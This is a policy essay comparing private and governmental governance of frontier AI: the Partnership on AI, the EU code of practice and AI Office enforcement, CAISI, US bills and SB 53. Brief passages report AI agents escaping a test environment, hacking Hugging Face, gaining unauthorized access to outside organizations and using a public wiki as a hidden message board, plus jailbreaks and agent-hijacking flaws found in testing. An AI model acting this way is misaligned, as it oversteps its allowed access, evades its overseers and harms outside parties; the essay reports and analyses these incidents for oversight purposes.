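Funding was less evenly balanced than seats. The founding companies paid for the early years with multi-year grants, and foundations began to contribute later. The Partnership treats corporate money as general support, so no company can pay for a particular project. But a company that dislikes the Partnership's direction can still put pressure on it by withdrawing funding, which a human rights group with a small budget cannot do.

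The Partnership has about 100 member organizations, most of which are not companies. It has also been open to Chinese developers, though Baidu joined in 2018 and left in 2020. Because the Partnership is a 501(c)(3) charity, it has the same limits on lobbying as METR, but it can still take positions on policy. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*, the Partnership called for special visas for AI researchers and opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

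### Guidance that nobody checks

The Partnership mainly produces recommended practices. In October 2023 it released guidance on deploying foundation models, the large models on which others build products. A developer picks one of three levels of capability and one of four kinds of release, from a closed deployment to publishing the weights, and gets recommendations for that combination. For frontier models, the Partnership recommended that developers start with a staged release or restricted access, and consider open weights only after showing that they can manage the risks.

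In July 2024 Meta, a member of the Partnership, published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and described it as the first frontier-level open model. Meta had run its own tests for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons, so it may not have seen any conflict with the guidance. But the Partnership had no procedure for asking Meta to justify the decision, and a member that plainly disregarded the guidance would have faced at most criticism.

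The Partnership has gone a little further on synthetic media, such as AI-generated video. Ten organizations, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, backed its framework of practices in February 2023. The Partnership asks backers to publish case studies of how they applied the framework, which provides some evidence, though each backer chooses its own case.

### Why Access Now left

When Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI, it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding companies accountable. But it wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethics was not a sufficient policy tool without binding safeguards.

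Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had an increasingly small role, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also complained that members' views differed so radically that the resulting papers were of no use to it. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it recognized that the Partnership could not adopt such a position.

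Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behavior, and hoped that this work would produce results. Outsiders had little means of judging whether it did, because the Partnership published its member list but rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper.

More seats or staff might have kept civil society's role from shrinking, but they wouldn't have settled the dispute over facial recognition. A group that wants to ban a product can agree with the company that sells it on how to use it carefully, but if they discuss only that question, the company has already won the larger argument about a ban. Access Now was better off spending its time on governments that were considering bans.

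### The Global Network Initiative adds an assessor

A private body can check its members without statutory authority. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after critics accused American internet companies of helping the Chinese government censor and identify users. Members commit to principles for responding to government demands for censorship or personal data.

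Every few years, each member company pays an independent assessor accredited by the Initiative to examine its internal processes and a sample of actual government demands. The board then votes on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to apply the principles and improving over time. Companies hold half the board seats, not counting the chair's. As far as the Initiative's public reports show, the board has passed every company it has assessed.

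"Good faith" is a lenient standard, and assessors can't examine what the law keeps secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the Global Network Initiative in 2013 because companies could not speak freely about US surveillance orders. Still, an assessor who reads internal files learns things that neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the Partnership on AI would. A similar assessment of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks would be an improvement, even if the companies paid for it.

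### How the EU drafted its code

Article 56 of the AI Act directs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. These codes must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

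The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draft a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025 for the code. If there was no adequate code by August 2, the Commission could write common rules itself.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 30, 2024 | The AI Office invites participants and opens a consultation |
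| September 30, 2024 | First plenary meeting |
| November 14, 2024 | First draft |
| December 19, 2024 | Second draft |
| March 11, 2025 | Third draft |
| July 10, 2025 | Final code, about ten weeks late |
| August 1, 2025 | The Commission and the member states' AI Board confirm that the code is adequate |

Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported nearly 1,000 participants. The AI Office divided them into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. It appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, and required them to be independent of the providers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chaired the technical safeguards group. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group.

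The chairs wrote the text. Participants commented in writing on each draft and discussed it in online meetings, but they had no vote, and the chairs did not need their consensus. This made the process much faster than JTC 21's, and no company could block a passage by refusing to agree. But participants could not appeal when the chairs rejected their objections. A standards organization working this way would fail at least two of the five tests in Circular A-119, the ones on appeals and consensus.

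### Complaints about access and weaker drafts

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl accused the AI Office of giving developers privileged access. Large companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI attended dedicated workshops with the chairs. Most other participants submitted questions through an online polling tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The two groups also objected that the Commission had hired consultancies with commercial interests in AI to help run the process.

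The Commission had announced the workshops from the start. It justified them by saying that providers were the code's main addressees, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. It also maintained that everyone had been able to contribute through the working groups. These are reasonable arguments for talking to developers, since the chairs needed to know what was feasible, but they don't explain why the chairs couldn't have held equally small meetings with, say, security researchers or human rights groups.

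The complaint about weakened drafts mostly concerned the list of risks that every signatory must assess. In the third draft, the chairs moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy from this list to one that companies only had to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that this rewrote the law. The chairs described the draft as more streamlined and responsive to the comments they had received. The final code requires signatories to always assess four risks and to look for others in areas that still include fundamental rights.

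Industry complained that the code was too strict. Shortly before the code was published, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act's main rules. The US government also objected and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

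Anyone can compare the code's three drafts with the final text and see which requirements were dropped, whereas the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI rarely make such comparisons possible. The criticism the chairs received from both directions doesn't prove that they got the balance right.

### Who signed, and what they get

Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign. The list has since changed, and the European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 that accept the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many smaller European companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

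Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out that the code's text describes it as guidance that adds no obligations to those in the Act. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. No major Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list of signatories.

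A signatory can show compliance with the Act by following the code, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* says this brings less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. Following the code carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, which gives a presumption of conformity. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must consider commitments made in a code when it sets a fine.

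A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission tells non-signatories in its guidelines to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail. It also suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. Meta rejected the code but still has to deal with it, because the AI Office uses it to assess signatories and non-signatories alike.

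### What the safety chapter requires

The safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluator METR, shows what a developer following the chapter might write.

The developer first adopts a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. The developer must assess four risks for each model: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. For each risk, it defines tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its current models have not reached, and lists the safeguards each tier needs. It runs lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release. It generally repeats the full assessment every six months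 for its most capable model on the market.

If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It must give outside evaluators access to the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the kind of incident. A developer must send a first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm. SB 53 covers stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured.

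The code leaves developers to set their own risk tiers. For cyberattacks, METR suggests a tier for models that succeed half the time at offensive tasks that take a median human expert eight hours, but it notes that developers may choose differently. The EU code therefore shares the main weakness of the voluntary frameworks, which is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can at least read the company's reasoning and object.

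### Has the code changed company frameworks?

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company safety policies allows a rough test of whether the code's signatories had stronger policies. Seven of the twelve companies had signed at least the safety chapter. Four of these, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had all nine elements that METR looked for, but so did Meta and the Emirati company G42, neither of which had signed. Among the other signatories, Amazon's policy lacked one element, xAI's three and Cohere's five. Five months after the code was published, whether a company had signed it was a poor guide to the strength of its public policy.

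This is limited evidence, because the chapter doesn't bind a signatory like Cohere unless it has a model with systemic risk, and companies may give the AI Office a fuller framework than they publish.

Any influence of the code should be easier to see in how companies treat harmful manipulation, since most of their early policies concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code came out, though it may have been planning this anyway. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in its framework in April 2025, but as a signatory of the code it still has to assess manipulation.

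METR's example also shows how one document can combine the code and SB 53. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the EU code. By November, METR had added California's requirements and marked the source of each passage. METR warns that the document may not fully comply with either the code or the law. But if a developer can satisfy both governments with one document, it has little reason to write a weaker one for California.

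### The AI Office's powers

The duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gives enforcement against model providers to the Commission alone, not to national authorities. The postponement of the high-risk rules didn't affect this enforcement.

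The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and it held many in the first year. If the talks fail, the Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Office orders such a measure, the provider may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

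The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so for a company with €100 million the ceiling is 15% of turnover. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover exceeds €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1%, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for these failures as for breaches of the main duties.

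A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The Office is small. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

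### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these "simple" requests were not as simple as their title suggested, and that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

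By then the Commission had incidents to investigate. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had also filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, but a Commission spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived. He did say that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

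In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In November, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

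By late November 2026 the Commission had announced no fine and no order against a model, which is unremarkable after less than four months. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took two years to fine X after opening its case in December 2023. The draft procedural rules for the AI Office also allow for long cases. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years.

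The Act may not cover the incidents at all. Lawyers told Constantin that it exempts testing, since it doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can answer that its guidelines, which METR quotes, treat a model's life cycle as beginning with the main training run and require providers to manage systemic risk throughout it. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, but its developer didn't set this up as a real-world test, so this limit may help the Commission less than it seems to.

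### What the statute adds

The AI Act put pressure on developers to agree on the code of practice. They knew that if the talks collapsed, the Commission could write the rules without them, and that their duties would begin in August 2025 either way. Members of the Partnership on AI had no such deadline, and if they couldn't agree on facial recognition, they could publish something vaguer or nothing.

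The statute also changes the consequences of leaving or refusing to join. When Access Now left the Partnership, it gave up its influence over the members, and the companies carried on as before. A company that leaves loses even less, because it has no continuing duties. Meta refused to sign the EU code but kept the same legal duties, and it was left with a more laborious way of proving that it meets them.

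Finally, the AI Office can compel answers. The Global Network Initiative's assessors see only what a member agrees to show them, and METR depends on developers' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic also began by choosing which documents to hand over, but the AI Office could reject their selection and demand more, and misleading answers could bring a fine. To use this power well, the Office needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. The Future Society and other groups pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

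A statute doesn't make the drafting fairer, however. Developers had the best access to the chairs of the EU code, just as they had the most money in the Partnership, and legal force makes any concession they won more valuable to them. Legal force also limits the norm to what the law covers. A private body could decide on its own that its guidance covers models still in testing, but the Commission may have to persuade a court that the law applies to them.

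## CAISI and the bills that would create a US regulator

The United States has no federal agency with powers like those of the EU's AI Office. Its nearest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models when their developers agree to it. During 2026, members of Congress introduced several bills that would give the government more authority over frontier AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic each drafted its own plan. Congress had passed none of these by early December, so frontier developers' main legal duties in the United States still came from state laws such as California's SB 53.

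### From safety institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. The administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the institute access to their major new models before and after release.

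One of the first models the institute tested was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks the institute tried got past the model's built-in safeguards. The institute published this finding in a joint report with its British counterpart about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on taking office in January 2025. In June, without a vote in Congress, his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new mission as the industry's main point of contact in government for voluntary testing. CAISI focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it evaluates both American and foreign models.

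CAISI continued to work with developers. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The Frontier Model Forum has not given an example this specific for its information-sharing agreement.

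CAISI does this with little money. It had a staff of a few dozen in its first years, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. METR, a private charity, raised about seven times that sum in six months of 2026.

### What CAISI can do without a statute

A Commerce Secretary created CAISI, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) notes, and a later Secretary could close it. Congress has told NIST to support voluntary AI standards, so CAISI has legal authority to write guidance, run tests and sign agreements. But it can't make a developer hand over a model or answer questions, and it can't fine anyone or delay a release.

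CAISI's advantage over a private evaluator is access to classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is classified. METR can't get it, and the companies have only a few employees with the clearance to see it. CAISI can also ask other agencies to help with the tests.

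In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill becomes law, no Secretary will be able to abolish the office. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, because an authorization only permits spending.

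Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal measurements under their testing agreements, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, one of the bill's leaders. The office describes the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. But a developer that objected to the questions could still decline to renew its agreement.

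Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute has no statutory powers and can't stop a release, but it has far more resources. The British government founded it in November 2023, also as a "safety" institute, and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of a government department and tests unreleased models by agreement with the developers. Its budget is around £66 million a year, it employs more than 100 technical staff, and it funds outside research, including METR's. Its work shows that a government can learn a lot about frontier models without legislation if it pays for the people to do the testing.

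### How the White House acted in summer 2026

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, in early June 2026. It set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers can let the government preview a model before its public release. The reviews are voluntary partly because an executive order directs federal agencies, and a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose duties on private companies.

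That summer the administration also placed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5 and pressured OpenAI. There was no federal safety standard for frontier models that either company could have broken.

Export controls normally require a company to get a license before it sends a controlled technology abroad, and they can also cover sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. They determine who may have a model, but they don't specify which tests or safeguards would make it acceptable. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual public comment process and from most court review. The government can therefore act within days, which is valuable if a model is dangerous, but a company has no published test to pass and little chance of an appeal. Informal pressure is even harder to challenge, since there may be no written decision.

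These interventions also make the order's voluntary reviews look less voluntary, because a developer that knows the government can restrict its next model has a good reason to offer a preview.

### Limits on a government norm-setter

If Congress gave an agency power over frontier AI, the agency would have to follow rules that don't apply to a trade association or a charity.

The first is notice-and-comment rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency issuing a binding rule must publish a proposal, let the public comment, and explain its final decision. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection. The process often takes more than a year. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report large training runs and safety test results. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the executive order behind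 it four months later. CAISI can publish guidance quickly because guidance needs no comment period, but guidance doesn't bind anyone.

Agencies also need clear instructions from Congress. After *Loper Bright* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that stretched an old law to cover AI would have a weaker case in court than one acting under a new AI law.

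The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 restricts federal agencies' private meetings with groups of outside advisers. If an agency sets up a group that includes outsiders to get the group's collective advice, it must write a charter, balance the membership, announce meetings and normally open them to the public, though it can close sessions on classified matters or trade secrets. The Commerce Department couldn't gather the Frontier Model Forum's six members each month to recommend danger thresholds without following these rules. It could talk to each company separately, or send its staff to a private standards committee.

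Federal law also bars agencies from spending appropriated money on campaigns to influence Congress. CAISI's director may testify that a bill's threshold is badly designed, usually after the White House budget office clears the testimony, but may not use appropriated money for advertisements asking voters to call their representatives. A charity may run such advertisements within its lobbying limits.

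Civil service pay is another difficulty. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out at a little under $200,000, and AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress can grant exceptions, as it did for the office that distributes semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS Act. OpenAI has asked for similar hiring rules for CAISI.

The last limit is presidential control. The 1914 act that created the Federal Trade Commission allowed the president to remove commissioners only for cause, and the Supreme Court upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court sided with Trump, who had fired commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without citing any such cause. If Congress created an AI commission on the same model, the president could probably remove its members without cause too.

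This result is defensible, since voters can hold a president, but not unelected commissioners, responsible for an agency's decisions. But it also means AI safety standards could change with each administration, as CAISI's mission did, or that a president could ease them for a favored company. A bill can still require written findings, publication and court review. Some conclude instead that private bodies should write the rules under an agency's supervision, as self-regulatory organizations do.

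### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which industry, civil society and labor groups had opposed. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, and the provisions described here are from the July version.

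As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The bill doesn't mention CAISI. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which is a very short deadline for a contested rule. Each developer would still write its own framework and choose its own risk thresholds.

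The duties increase with a developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

| Category | Three-year revenue | Three-year AI spending | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report incidents and publish a report with each new model |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
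| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

All three categories require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53. A large developer must meet both financial tests, so a laboratory that had spent billions on training but sold almost nothing would not count as large. It could use a very capable model internally while avoiding the framework and the audit.

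The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, which is odd because training methods are becoming more efficient. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be as dangerous as today's largest, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, whereas in the ongoing assessment, a licensed independent verification organization judges whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

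Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the expected benefits were only $50 billion, the same model with the same safeguards would fail. The more useful a model is, the more danger the bill would allow, and the developer would have both the best information about its benefits and a strong incentive to overstate them. The test also doesn't distinguish between the people who benefit and the people who bear the risk.

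The bill is stricter than SB 53 on incidents. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and theft of model weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 didn't cover, would probably have counted as an incident. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and every day would count as a new violation.

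### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would not require advance approval to release a model. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could reject the advice.

An emergency order would start as a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. If the Secretary served one on March 1, the developer would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have to decide within 30 days, by April 10, and the order would lapse on April 15 unless a final order had replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new written finding each time.

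Before the final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for more than six weeks before any judge considered whether the evidence supported the decision. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

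The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster isn't close. Since a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, the Secretary could argue that many frontier models already meet the definition. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

The bill would also limit improvised interventions like those of summer 2026. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. But an administration could easily avoid this restriction by giving a different reason for export controls, such as keeping a model from a foreign rival.

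### State law and whistleblowers

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. SB 53 mainly covers transparency and incident reporting and doesn't require outside audits. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, Roll Call reported, but the July version sets no end date. It leaves states free to protect minors, enforce general laws, and set conditions for their own purchases of AI.

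The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. If it means duties that the federal act doesn't contain, SB 53 would lose most of its force where the two laws differ. If it means duties that states create after the federal act passes, California could keep enforcing its law. Either way, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers for the federal penalties.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the override and objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an engineer who learned that a company was ignoring its own framework, before any incident had occurred, would have no federal channel for reporting it and no protection against being fired. SB 53 protects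 employees who report certain dangers.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. His news release, which Targeted News Service carried, described the bill as regulation to ensure oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks. He wanted legislation to require such monitors at every company.

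American bank supervisors already keep examiners on site at the largest banks. The approach suits frontier AI because some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a powerful model internally, before a test at release could catch them. But monitors who spend years in a company's offices may adopt its view of what is normal.

Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have also proposed the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will die, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Schiff introduced his bill a month before then, so it is best understood as an opening position for the next Congress.

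### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation on June 2, the day after the executive order and the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules for frontier AI.

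OpenAI's central proposal is to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response but would still decide whether to release the model, because CAISI could not approve or block releases. OpenAI also wants yearly outside audits, CAISI certification of private assessors, and a ban on federal agencies using frontier systems that have not had a recognized evaluation.

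A tester without a veto has some advantages. Its staff can report a worrying result without having to decide whether to halt a product worth billions, and a company may be more open with an office that can't punish it. CAISI also wouldn't have to vouch for the models that companies release. But a company that ignored a recommendation would face only bad publicity and perhaps lost federal sales. That limited power is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument that democratic institutions should decide about the pace of AI.

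The blueprint also sets a deadline for evaluations, and if CAISI lacked the staff or computers to meet it, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies need some protection from endless delay, but under this rule an underfunded CAISI would leave them almost unregulated. OpenAI asks Congress to fund the office properly first and proposes to start mandatory evaluations only once CAISI is ready. The start date would then depend on appropriations, which the industry can lobby against.

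Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, then override state laws on the same risks. States would keep control of matters such as youth protection and energy. OpenAI also wants legal certainty for developers that share threat information and test methods, which would ease the antitrust concerns that limit the Frontier Model Forum.

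On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and leaves the developer to sue, so Anthropic's draft would instead make the government go to court, and a slow case would benefit the developer. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

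A company is allowed to lobby for its own bill, and its engineers may know better than congressional staff what an evaluation can measure. The leak is more troubling for what it suggests about the usual process, because without the draft Politico obtained, outsiders would have found it much harder to tell which provisions of a later bill came from the company it would regulate.

The main differences between the arrangements are these:

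| | Who writes the standards | Who tests | Who can block a release | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | CAISI, as guidance | CAISI, if the developer agrees | CAISI can't | Already operating |
| SB 53 | Each developer, on topics the legislature listed | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | Nobody under the act | January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Each developer, above a federal minimum | The developer, an auditor, and a licensed verifier for the largest | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Federal rules due in 180 days, most company duties after a year |
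| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers and CAISI | CAISI, plus certified assessors | Nobody | When CAISI has the capacity |

### SB 53, a norm written by a legislature

California's legislature wrote the main duties for frontier AI into SB 53 itself and gave existing state offices, rather than a new regulator, the job of receiving reports and suing violators. This avoids the slow rulemaking that a new agency would need. A legislature also doesn't have to publish a proposal for comment or answer objections. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, recent amendments to SB 53 had gone into print only late in the week before it analyzed the bill.

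The disadvantage is that only another bill can change SB 53. A state department will recommend updates to its definitions each year, but the legislature has to vote on them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal Under Secretary could revise requirements for frameworks as often as necessary.

Much of SB 53 turned existing practice into law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers don't need to write anything more to comply if they already publish the required information in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A less familiar provision requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months, any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public doesn't see these assessments, but the state receives them even if the company never releases the model.

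SB 53's greatest weakness is in checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to do this, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Lawsuits and publicity over a false statement to the state could do such a company more damage than the fine.

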